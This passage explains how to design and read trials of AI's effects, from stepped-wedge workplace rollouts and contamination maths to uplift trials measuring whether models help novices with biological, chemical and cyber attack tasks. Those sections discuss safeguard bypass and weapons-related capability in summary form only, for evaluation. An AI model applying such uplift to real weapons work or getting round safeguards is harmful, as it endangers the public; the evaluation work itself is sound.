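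Poor reporting makes such errors hard to spot. In *Stepped wedge cluster randomized controlled trial designs*, Grayling, Wason and Mander (2017) checked 39 completed trials against a list of items that a report should contain. The median item appeared in only two thirds of the reports.

### Why the order must be random

A firm that staggers its rollout without drawing lots will probably start with the teams that are most eager or best prepared. Suppose these teams form group A and their output was already rising by two reports a month, while group D's output is flat. Both groups finish 60 reports per team in month 1. By month 4, group A finishes 66 and group D still finishes 60, so an AI with no effect appears to add 6 reports per team. The team terms can't correct this because they remove only constant differences between teams, and the period terms can't because they assume that all teams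 share the same trend.

Some teams will still improve faster than others when the order is random. But those teams are as likely to get the AI late as early, so their progress doesn't systematically bias the results in its favour.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a non-random rollout in which customer-support agents got an AI assistant at different times. Staggered dates are better than a single launch date because researchers can compare agents who have the tool with agents who are still waiting for it. But researchers must then assume that both groups' performance would have changed at the same pace without the tool. They can check whether the paces matched before the tool arrived, but not whether they would have continued to match. If managers gave the tool first to agents who were about to receive easier calls, the earlier records would show matching paces and the estimate would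 still be wrong.

Hargreaves and colleagues wrote their paper in response to a hospital study whose investigators had decided against randomising. The investigators planned to introduce a programme on antibiotic use to four wards, in an order based on how many pneumonia patients each ward expected, and to see whether patients went home sooner. They thought randomising would add little, because patients went to whichever ward had a free bed. Hargreaves and colleagues object that if the programme shortened stays in the first ward, that ward would have more free beds and might start to receive different patients.

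The same thing could happen in an office. If group A's teams finish their reports early, a manager may send them the next urgent request, and by month 3 they are doing different work from everyone else. Randomising the order wouldn't prevent this, so before the trial starts, the firm should also set a rule for allocating work and keep to it.

Randomising only part of the order gives less protection against bias. PROUST drew the order only within each of three geographic areas. If each area had two clusters, the draw had 8 possible results (2 × 2 × 2), compared with 720 if all six clusters had been ordered freely. A different trend in one area could still have biased the trial's estimate. The example firm could instead stratify its draw so that each group of six contains a similar mix of clients and locations.

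### Setting-up time and late starts

In the basic model, AI has its full effect on a team as soon as X changes from 0 to 1. In practice, people may spend the first weeks training, getting permissions and making mistakes. Hussey and Hughes calculated that a trial is less likely to detect an intervention's effect if the intervention has half its effect in the first period, 80% in the second and all of it from the third. Extra months of measurement at the end recover only part of the lost ability to detect the effect.

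They recommend making each period long enough for the full effect to appear. Three-month periods would lengthen the firm's trial from five months to fifteen, and the AI would probably change before the end.

Davey and colleagues describe other ways to handle the setting-up time. Researchers can leave it out of the analysis, count it as time without AI, or give X a value between 0 and 1. Each option has a drawback. Leaving out every group's first month with AI would discard four of the ten 1s in the firm's table, including all of group D's. Counting that month as time without AI could exaggerate the tool's benefit, because if training slows a team down, the slow month lowers the average for work without AI. An employer will want to know about that disruption anyway, so it makes sense to report the first month separately. The firm should choose its method before it sees any results.

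Rollouts are also sometimes delayed. If a security review holds up group C until month 5, the main analysis should still treat the group as having AI from month 4, as in any intention-to-treat analysis. Using the actual start dates can bias the result, because overloaded teams are the most likely to ask for a postponement and their output is unusual for other reasons. It might do little harm if the cause of the delay has nothing to do with the teams.

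In a standard stepped-wedge trial, the firm has to measure every cluster from the start, so all of them must be ready on the same day, even those that won't get AI for months. Kasza, Bowden and colleagues (2022), in *The batched stepped wedge design*, instead propose that clusters join in batches, each of which is a small stepped-wedge trial of its own. For example, 12 of the firm's teams could begin the trial in January, with three starting to use AI at each step, and the other 12 could begin whenever their office is ready.

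Kasza and colleagues recommend separate period terms for each batch, so that the January and June batches can follow different trends. With these terms, identical batches and a linear model, two batches of 12 teams give the same precision as one trial of 24 teams, however long the gap between batches.

A batched design could suit a trial that covers several firms, with each firm as a batch, because the firms are unlikely to sign their contracts in the same month or share a busy season. However, the basic version assumes that the effect is the same in every batch. If the vendor releases a new model between January and June, the combined estimate averages the effects of two different tools, so the trial's report should also give separate results for each batch.

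### Stepped wedge or delayed access?

A firm can make managers the same promise with a simpler design, a parallel trial in which the control teams get AI when the comparison ends. If 12 teams start using AI in month 2 and the other 12 in month 5, the average wait is two and a half months and the longest is four, the same as in the stepped-wedge schedule.

According to Hussey and Hughes's formula, a stepped wedge is modestly more precise than a delayed-access trial if each team's output is fairly steady. If the correlation between a team's output in any two months is 0.7, the delayed-access trial would need about 28 teams to match the precision of a stepped wedge with 24. If the correlation is below 0.25, the delayed-access trial is more precise.

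But the stepped wedge relies more on horizontal comparisons, so its estimate depends more on modelling the trend correctly. Hargreaves and colleagues advise researchers to check the combined estimate against vertical comparisons, which don't depend on that model. Delayed access is better suited to this check because it compares 12 teams with 12 others in each of months 2, 3 and 4, and an even split is the most precise way to compare 24 teams. The stepped wedge splits the teams evenly only in month 3. In months 2 and 4, it compares six teams with 18.

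Delayed access also shows more about slow effects. If a review queue takes three months to build up, measuring its effect requires comparing teams in their third month of AI use with teams that have never had it. In month 4, delayed access has 12 teams of each kind, while the stepped wedge has only six.

The stepped wedge has an advantage over the delayed-access trial when the firm can't set up many teams at once, because trainers handle six teams at a time instead of 12. Brown and Lilford consider the stepped wedge particularly relevant in such cases, and also when people expect the intervention to do more good than harm. Trials of AI are often meant to find out whether that expectation is right.

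The choice of design therefore depends largely on whether the firm has already decided to deploy. If it has, and it has too few trainers to start every team at once, a stepped wedge can measure the effect of the rollout. If it is still deciding whether to buy 192 licences, it should start with 12 teams and look at the results after month 4, while it can still cancel the rest. It would then have to tell the control teams' managers that their teams' access depends on those results, and some may refuse to take part.

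## Trials of uplift in dangerous capabilities

AI companies and governments try to measure early on how much a model helps people make weapons, because a company can't easily take back a model once it's released, especially if anyone can download it. Most of their trials give people with little training a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, then compare those who have AI with those who have only web search.

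### How the question changes

Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they recruit students or professionals. Paskov and colleagues point out that these participants have different motives and constraints from a real attacker. A student paid by the hour may give up after a few failures, while a determined attacker might keep trying for a year.

Rare successes also matter more than averages. Suppose nobody can complete a dangerous task without AI, and 2% of people can complete it with AI. The typical participant gets no further than before, so a trial that compared average progress would show almost no effect. A trial that counted successes could also miss the change, because if 77 people had AI, there would be a 21% chance (0.98^77) that none of them succeeded.

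Most trials of uplift in dangerous capabilities test people working alone, so they are a poor guide to how much AI would help an organised group. If AI doubles each person's chance of success from 5% to 10%, and five people each try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 23% to 41%, which is less than double. Five people who divided the work by skill might gain more or less than that.

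Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that tie a model's release, or the safeguards around it, to how much dangerous help it gives. The decision usually depends on whether this uplift exceeds a limit, so the company needs to know whether the uplift *could* be above the limit, as well as the best estimate. A small trial is more likely to miss a real effect, which is a risk for a drug company trying to show that its drug works but an advantage for an AI company hoping to find no dangerous uplift.

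Finding no uplift on one path to a harmful outcome also doesn't rule it out on others. One of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed made this point about misuse studies, which have to pick a single path to test.

### What a ratio leaves out

The early studies were small and mostly tested planning on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ones. RAND, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either web search alone or web search and a language model. It found no significant difference in the viability of their plans (p = 0.64). The study compared whole teams, as trials of working teams do, but with 15 teams it could detect only a very large effect, and the models dated from summer 2023.

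OpenAI followed in 2024 with a trial of 100 people, half of them experts and half students, who used either web search alone or web search and GPT-4. It found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. Such corrections reduce false alarms but cause trials to miss more real effects. That trade-off is sensible for a drug company's claims about its own product, but questionable when the danger is in missing a real effect.

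In 2025, Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times with its model Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4, from trials with eight to ten people per condition. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under a stricter safety level.

A ratio means little without the base rate, which is how often people succeed without AI. The table applies a ratio of 2.5 to three base rates.

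| Success without AI | Success with AI | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 1.5 |
| 4% | 10% | 60 |
| 30% | 75% | 450 |

Ratios of scores have the same problem. A 2.5-fold increase could take a plan from 10 marks out of 100 to 25, and leave it useless, or from 36 to 90. The largest possible ratio also depends on the base rate. If half of the control group succeeds, AI can at most double the success rate.

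Readers can easily mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of accuracies, as Zhang and colleagues' own study shows. They gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computing tasks from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In their paper's summary, they describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate. That number is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it. Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, a factor of 3.4. The two measures are fairly close at such low rates, but they diverge as success becomes more common. With a base rate of 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, a factor of only 1.6.

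An increase from 5% to 17% is still large, and on three of the four test sets with expert results, novices with AI did better than experts without it. The design was not fully random, since ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with and without AI. More importantly, AI alone often scored higher than the novices using it, with 61% against 42% on one test set. In those cases the novices got less from the AI than it could provide, so a trial of more practised users might find greater uplift.

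One of the eight test sets showed no benefit from AI: participants without it scored 58%, and those with it scored 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key published paper for that test set. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the need for AI, because nobody had to search for the paper. If so, AI's uplift on some of the other tests may come partly from helping people find information, and would shrink for anyone who already had the right document.

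The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than web search alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Someone would still have to carry out the protocol to recreate the virus.

### The case for a large confirmatory trial

In a confirmatory trial, researchers fix the hypothesis, main outcome and analysis in advance, and test enough people to get a clear answer. Supporters of such trials can point to flaws in the earlier studies. With ten people per arm, one unusually able participant can change the result, and testing people on paper leaves out the hands-on skill that many biologists regard as the main obstacle for a beginner.

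Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a trial in the summer of 2025 that addressed both problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working on five tasks in a real laboratory. Together, the tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus, using harmless materials. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and received only safety training.

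An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and web search, and 76 to use web search only. The AI arm had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. For the other arm, the researchers blocked AI tools on the study's laptops and network. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, so the arms didn't differ in training. The staff who tested the samples didn't know which arm each one came from.

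The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

### How low success rates destroyed the trial's power

Hong and colleagues had assumed that far more people would finish: 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 successes in one arm and 31 in the other. At those rates, about 75 people per arm give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Experts and skilled forecasters who were surveyed predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were still far too high.

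The outcome could miss a real effect because it required success at three tasks in a row. Suppose 40% of people succeed at each task, independently of the others. Only 0.4³ = 6.4% then succeed at all three. If AI makes people 20% more likely to succeed at each task, so that 48% do, the rate for all three rises to 11.1%, an increase of 73%. In a trial of this size, even that substantial effect would show up as about nine successes instead of five, which could easily be luck.

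Molecular cloning accounted for much of the shortfall. The researchers had expected 85.5% of the AI arm to succeed at it, but only 12 of 77 (16%) did.

The web-search arm had five successes, so the AI arm would have needed at least 13 to pass the trial's significance test, a rate more than two and a half times as high. If AI had doubled the success rate, we would expect about ten successes in the AI arm, too few to pass. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

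To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed roughly 350 people per arm, more than four times as many as it had. A bigger pilot might have exposed the problem before the researchers chose a sample size, and could also have led them to pick a main outcome that more people reached.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 means that the main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it, so the result is not evidence that AI has no effect.

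The trial is more informative about the absolute success rate. Four of the 77 participants in the AI arm succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%, well below the 40% in the plan. This is good evidence that most novices like these could not finish the three tasks in eight weeks with the models of mid-2025. An upper limit of 13% is more useful than a ratio between 0.24 and 2.62 to a government that wants to know how many people could suddenly do this work.

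The other results suggest a modest benefit. On cell culture, the easiest of the three core tasks, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). The difference was larger and statistically significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. But attendance was measured after randomisation, so this comparison could be biased in the same way as a workplace trial that drops people who ignore the tool.

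Hong and colleagues fitted a model that pooled all five tasks. It assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so each task adds some information about the others. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The estimate for completing the three core tasks is slightly lower, at 1.32. Pooling uses more of the data, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, and the estimates depend on how similar the effects on different tasks are.

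They also recorded how far each person got. On 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, the AI arm had a higher completion rate than the control arm. The steps came in sequence, so anyone who reached a late one had also passed the earlier ones, which makes the 21 results weaker evidence than if they were independent. When they modelled progress on each task separately, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%. AI seems to have helped people start and make progress, although it didn't detectably raise the number who finished.

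### The case for description

In December 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States argued that uplift studies should abandon significance tests. Their paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), reports a pilot in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Five used web search alone, and five used web search and ChatGPT. Within two attempts, three people in the web-search group and four in the ChatGPT group finished the procedure. A later test confirmed the intended product for two of the finishers in the web-search group and three in the ChatGPT group.

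If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour half the time. With five people per group, only a gap of four or more would pass the usual one-sided test. The observers also helped people who got stuck, which makes the completion rates hard to interpret.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue, without relying on these numbers, that a formal test doesn't make sense because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would split a procedure into segments, have everyone attempt each one even after failing an earlier one, and record the mistakes people make. Researchers would then learn how AI changes what people do and where a company could intervene.

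For example, the study found two problems that a success rate would not have revealed. In the pilot, a model that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button, which they found very confusing. The researchers suggest that companies could exploit this weakness by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment. In the final version, ChatGPT's written answers avoided the error but were often so long that they slowed people down.

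One weakness in Romero-Severson and colleagues' argument is the claim that regulators and developers don't currently need an unambiguous "go/no-go" answer from these studies. Anthropic's small trials had already influenced which safety level it applied to a model. A company that must soon decide whether to release a model needs some estimate of how much the model helps people, which a list of mistakes doesn't provide.

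Their rule for sample size also gives too small a sample to detect rare successes reliably. They suggest that if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the AI group should have about 100 people, to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, the chance of seeing even one such success is only 63%. Raising it to 95% would take about 300 people. The approach was meant to avoid the need for large samples, but it still needs them when successes are rare.

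The two sides disagree less about how to choose a task than about significance. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a task that hardly anyone can finish without AI, because an easy task leaves no room for improvement. Active Site's trial shows that a task can also be too hard, so that hardly anyone finishes it even with AI. Measuring segments of the task separately helps with both problems, because it gives a confirmatory trial outcomes that are neither very common nor very rare. It also gives a descriptive study the detail it needs.

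Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release requires a randomised comparison, reported with an uncertainty interval. Decision-makers who have already chosen to add safeguards, and want to know which kind of help to block, will learn more from observing how people work. A large trial with good records can inform both decisions, but a trial with ten people is too small to show whether the model is safe enough to release, however closely they are observed.

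### What the transcripts added

Active Site kept its participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks, and these records later changed the interpretation of its result. Some people had taken the low success rates as proof that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that a chatbot can't teach, while others thought the models hadn't been good enough. In November 2026, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published an analysis of the records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It supports the second explanation more than the original figures did. It concentrates on the molecular cloning task, which began with choices that participants could make entirely on a computer.

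In the AI arm, 60 people requested materials for this task and 12 succeeded. The original analysis overstated how many failed at the bench. It counted 56 people as choosing correctly, which implied 44 bench failures, but many of the 56 had requested a range of materials that merely included the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, leaving 29. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%.

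Bad advice explains only part of the low success rate, since 17 people had a workable plan and still failed. If the 41% success rate had applied to all 60 people, about 25 would have succeeded at this task, roughly twice as many as did. But 41% may be too high for the others, because people who spotted or avoided the AI's mistakes were probably more capable in other ways. The figures cover only the AI arm, so they don't show how the gap between the arms would have changed.

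Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and they suggest that a new trial could show greater uplift. Citing Active Site's result as reassurance about current models is therefore risky. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their own result as a worst case.

The analysis also suggests a cheaper way to keep results up to date. Researchers can put the questions novices asked to each new model and have experts check the answers. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly propose running one large trial, finding exactly where AI helps or fails, and turning those moments into a test for later models. Such tests would show whether the advice has improved, but not whether novices would follow the better advice or ask the same questions once the conversation took a different turn.

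### Testing against a limit

If a decision depends on whether uplift exceeds a limit, someone has to set that limit, preferably before seeing the results. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, mostly from Amazon, published a framework for doing this and applied it to an unreleased model. In the study, 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group planned without AI, another planned with it, and a third planned without AI on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

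The design separates what AI adds to a new plan from what it adds to an existing one. AI counts as giving material uplift only if at least one measure shows, in both comparisons, a difference that is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and at least 10% of the measure's range (10 points on a scale from 0 to 100). Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and in a second round of testing the model no longer exceeded the limits.

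Fixing the rule in advance is an improvement because nobody can move the limit after seeing the result. But the rule gives only a pass or fail, and a trial can pass even when there is a substantial probability that uplift exceeds the limit. Suppose AI improves scores by an estimated 8 points, with a standard error of 5. The framework would not count this as material uplift, because 8 is below the limit of 10. If we had no other information, the probability that the true effect is above 10 would still be about 34%.

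The rule is also lenient near the limit. If AI's true effect is exactly 10 points, the estimate will fall below 10 about half the time, however many people take part. The model fails on a measure only if the estimate clears 10 points and is significant in both comparisons. Using more measures gives the model more chances to fail, but on any one measure, the rule is much better at avoiding false alarms than at catching a real effect just above the limit.

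The before-and-after comparison of revised plans also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of extra time. Everyone who revised a plan used AI, so the improvement on the second day includes whatever people would have gained from another four hours' work without it. A group that revised its plans using only web search would fix this.

The limits can be uncertain. One of the framework's other criteria compares experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success with how often real plots have succeeded. For one kind of weapon, three of 42 recorded plots reached the stage in question. This gives a limit of 7%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. More fundamentally, nobody carried out the plans, so every score is an expert's guess about what would have happened.

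A trial can estimate the probability that the effect exceeds a limit if it reports a full distribution for the effect, as Active Site's pooled analysis does. Suppose the limit is a doubling of the success rate on a typical task. If the distribution is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the published ratio of 1.42 and its interval imply a probability of about 13% that the true ratio is above 2. For a limit of 1.5 times, the probability is about 41%. No trial can determine whether a 13% chance is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm the uplift could do and what the safeguards would cost.

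Researchers can also choose the sample size based on the limit. To rule out a doubling, the whole confidence interval for the ratio has to lie below 2. Suppose AI has no effect, and the researchers want a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling with 95% confidence. They need roughly 500 people per arm if 6.6% of people succeed without AI, but only about 85 if 30% do. A trial not much larger than Active Site's could have given a useful answer, at least about part of the work, if its main outcome had been one that three in ten beginners could reach.

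### Trials of cyberattacks

Computer security is in some ways easier to study, because participants need no laboratory and can attack practice systems. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned and that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. In the trial, 157 people at different skill levels attempted a set of security challenges, half of them with AI tools and half without.

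The result resembled Active Site's. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that participants struggled even with AI and that the uplift was not statistically significant. As with Active Site's core tasks, hardly anyone solved the more difficult challenges, so these could add little to the comparison.

Such a result may not stay useful for long. By June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues had compared newer AI agents with human performance and concluded that the AI of April 2026 made offensive cyber skills far more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. These newer models came only a few months after the trial ended.

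Testing an agent by itself, one of METR's alternatives to its developer trials, is a better substitute for an uplift trial here than in ordinary programming. If an agent can complete a whole attack on a practice system after a simple instruction, the user's skill matters much less. Laboratory work still requires a person to carry it out, so an agent's score on a biology test is weaker evidence of uplift. Even in computer security, a person has to choose a target and get past the AI company's safeguards, and testing an agent without those safeguards doesn't measure how well a person could get past them.

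### What a report of such a trial should contain

Outsiders often can't judge these studies, because companies publish only a few lines about them. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that it was often hard to tell from a company's report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or carried out an intensive planning exercise. Some of the secrecy is justified, since a full description of a dangerous task could help someone carry it out.

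In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria include stating which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether the company decided this before the test. If details are too sensitive to publish, the company would give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The standard covers only how well a company reports its tests, so a weak study can score highly if its description is complete.

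The first version applies only to benchmarks, which are sets of questions that researchers put directly to a model. For uplift trials, McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary guidance based on interviews with people who have run them. They recommend that researchers explain how they chose the task, recruited participants and defined "novice", and that they report which models participants used, whether safeguards were on and how much AI training participants had. Many interviewees doubted that planning on paper was a good proxy for a real threat, which is a reason to read Gupta and colleagues' results cautiously.

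The guidance also tells researchers to be clear about what their trial had the power to show. They should report the number of successes and participants in each arm next to any ratio, and the smallest effect the trial could reliably have detected. Hong and colleagues published all of this, so outsiders can see that their main result is inconclusive. Stating only that there was "no significant uplift" would have been accurate but would have misled most readers.

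Finally, McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to report how they kept the control group from using AI and any known lapses. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 people in the web-search arm admitted in an exit survey that they had occasionally used AI to help with the study. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions, but that check doesn't account for anyone who used AI without admitting it.

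## How far contamination and spillover distort the comparison

Contamination occurs when people in the control arm use AI, as four people in Active Site's control arm admitted doing. Spillover occurs when AI affects people who never use it. Suppose Amira has a licence and Ben doesn't. Ben contaminates the control arm if he pastes a client's letter into a free chatbot on his phone. Spillover occurs if Amira shares an AI-written summary of a meeting and Ben reads it instead of asking three colleagues what happened. A tutorial by freeCodeCamp, a programming-education site, gives a less obvious example of spillover. Someone with an AI summariser writes shorter follow-up notes because they assume everyone has read the summary, so colleagues without the tool have less to read.

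An employer planning to buy AI for everyone will want to count the benefit of Amira's summary as part of the AI's effect. Ben's use of a chatbot usually only makes it harder to compare working with AI to working without it. Much of the disagreement over whether to randomise people or teams comes from treating spillover and contamination as one problem.

### How much contamination a trial can tolerate

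Suppose AI raises output by δ on average, and a share c of the control arm gets the full benefit. The control arm's average rises by cδ, so the measured effect is

δ − cδ = (1 − c)δ

The sample a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it has to detect. Contamination therefore multiplies the sample by

1 / (1 − c)²

If people in the control arm who use AI get only part of the benefit, c is the share who use it multiplied by the fraction of the benefit they get. For example, if 40% of the control arm use a free chatbot that is half as useful as the company's assistant, c is 20%.

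The table shows what this does to a trial that would need 100 people without contamination.

| Contamination, c | Measured effect if the true effect is 10% | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100 |
| 10% | 9% | 123 |
| 20% | 8% | 156 |
| 30% | 7% | 204 |
| 40% | 6% | 278 |

Randomising whole teams has its own cost, the design effect, which is 1.7 for the firm with teams of eight and ρ = 0.1. If whole-team assignment prevents all contamination, that trial needs 170 people. The two designs need the same number when

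c = 1 − 1/√(1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 1 − 1/√1.7 ≈ 23%

Below 23% contamination, randomising individuals takes fewer people. If ρ is 0.3, the break-even point rises to 43%.

Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, used this kind of comparison to argue that medical researchers were too quick to randomise groups. One of his examples is a trial of counselling for people at high risk of heart disease. It would have needed 1,282 participants with individual assignment, but the researchers randomised clusters and needed 2,000. Torgerson calculated that 2,000 individually randomised participants would have given the same power even if 20% of the control group had received the full benefit of the counselling.

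*Contamination* (Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to other designs, including stepped-wedge trials, and finds that the break-even point depends heavily on cluster size. With ρ at 0.05, an individually randomised trial can tolerate a little under 20% contamination when the alternative is randomising clusters of ten, and about 80% when the alternative is randomising clusters of 500. The case for randomising individuals is therefore much weaker for an office team than for a hospital. It gets slightly stronger if the firm gives AI to exactly four people in each team, which removes differences between teams from the comparison and, by the paper's formula, raises the firm's break-even point from 23% to 27%.

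These figures assume that teams are the same size, that there are many of them and that AI doesn't change how much output varies between people. They also assume that there is no spillover and that randomising teams prevents all contamination. The last two assumptions are doubtful for AI.

### What medical trials have measured

*A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* (Magill, Knight and colleagues, 2019) examined 234 trials in mental health. Only 23 reported what share of the control arm had received the treatment. Among those, the median was 13%, and the middle half ranged from 5% to 33%. Contamination of 13% would shrink a true effect of 10% to 8.7% and increase the required sample by about a third.

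Magill and colleagues also cite figures from other fields. Median contamination was 24% in eight trials of ways to get health professionals to follow guidelines. In a large Canadian trial of breast screening, 22% of the control arm had a mammogram elsewhere. So contamination is often near or below the firm's break-even point, but it was 33% or more in a quarter of the mental health trials that measured it.

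Those numbers could easily be too low for AI, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, which is much easier than getting a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. For this reason, one practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected much more cheating in AI trials than in drug trials.

Treatments that people can buy in a shop are a closer comparison. Magill and colleagues list two trials that tested such treatments with both individual and group assignment. One gave new mothers sleep advice that included using a bassinet. In the control arm, 72% used one when individuals were randomised and 62% when groups were. In the other trial, which measured the use of electric toothbrushes, the figures were 8% and 5%. Randomising groups made only a modest difference, presumably because most of the control participants who used these treatments hadn't got the idea from someone in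 the treatment arm.

Whole-team assignment will have the same weakness if people bring their own AI to work. Separating teams helps stop Ben borrowing Amira's login, but it doesn't stop him using a chatbot on his phone. If 15% of people in the control teams get the full benefit of AI from their own chatbots, randomising teams takes fewer people than randomising individuals only if contamination under individual assignment would exceed 1 − 0.85/√1.7, or 35%.

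Four trials in the review, including those two, estimated effects under both individual and group assignment, which allows a direct check on whether contamination shrinks results. If it does, effects should be smaller under individual assignment. They were smaller for only eight of the 21 outcomes, with one tie. Perhaps there was less contamination than the researchers feared, or randomising groups failed to prevent it. Magill and colleagues also suggest that group assignment may have introduced other biases. Four trials are too few to tell which of these explanations hold.

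Hemming and colleagues give a lot of weight to those other biases. Contamination pulls an estimate towards zero, so readers can treat the result as a lower bound, but recruiting people after they or their doctors know the assignment can push the estimate in either direction. Their example is a Ugandan trial in which six health facilities introduced, in stages, a drug to prevent heavy bleeding after home births. The numbers of women recruited into the two arms differed substantially, as did the proportions with HIV and anaemia. Hemming and colleagues calculate that an individually randomised trial of the same size could have tolerated about 50% contamination, far more than they think likely where the drug was scarce.

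This is a strong argument in medicine, but a firm can avoid most of the recruitment problem by fixing its list of team members before it assigns the teams. It then has to weigh contamination mainly against the loss of precision and the effect on spillover.

### Why a larger sample doesn't fix spillover

Suppose a trial could observe the firm's teams under three arrangements and found these average outputs per person, where 100 is the average for teams without AI.

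| | Members with AI | Members without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | | 100 |
| Half the team has AI | 110 | 104 |
| Everyone has AI | 118 | |

A trial that randomises people within half-equipped teams gives an effect of 110 − 104 = 6, while one that randomises whole teams gives 118 − 100 = 18. Both estimates are correct, but only the second is the effect of buying AI for everyone.

The estimate of 6 points is 12 points too low for two reasons. People without AI already produce 4 points more because their colleagues use it. And people with AI produce 8 points more when the whole team has it, perhaps because the team can then drop a weekly meeting. Recruiting ten times as many people would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 6 points.

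The dilution formula doesn't help either. If we treat the 4-point rise among people without AI as 40% contamination, since AI users gain 10 points, the corrected difference between the two groups is 6 / 0.6 = 10 points. That is still far below 18, because nobody in a half-equipped team experiences the effect of everyone having AI.

Spillover can also be harmful, and then the result isn't a lower bound. Suppose people without AI spend so much time correcting their colleagues' drafts that their output falls to 96. Giving AI to half the team now raises its average output by only 3 points, to 103, but the trial within teams shows an effect of 14 points, almost five times as large.

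The medical advice to randomise individuals is sound when researchers want to know what a treatment does for the person who gets it. But Hemming and colleagues themselves say that cluster trials are the only feasible choice when both direct and indirect effects matter. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* gives the example of vaccine trials, in which researchers may want the total effect and can regard contamination as desirable. An employer giving AI to whole teams is in a similar position. A regulator who wants to know how much AI helps a novice working alone, however, should try to block all interference.

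### Varying the share of each team that has AI

To measure the direct, spillover and total effects, a firm can use the two-stage design that Hudgens and Halloran analysed in 2008. The firm first randomises what share of each team gets licences, then randomises which members get them. The Honduran village trial similarly assigned each village a "dosage" before choosing households at random.

The firm could give no licences to eight of its teams, four licences to each of another eight, and eight licences to each of the rest. It could then estimate every number in the table: a direct effect of 6 in half-equipped teams, a spillover of 4 and a total effect of 18.

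It would also learn what a partial purchase is worth. Average output in the half-equipped teams is 107, so the first four licences add 7 points to a team's average and the other four add 11. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* discusses this kind of change in a whole group's average, which vaccine researchers call an overall effect. A manager who tried half the licences and assumed that the other half would also add 7 points would underestimate the value of equipping everyone.

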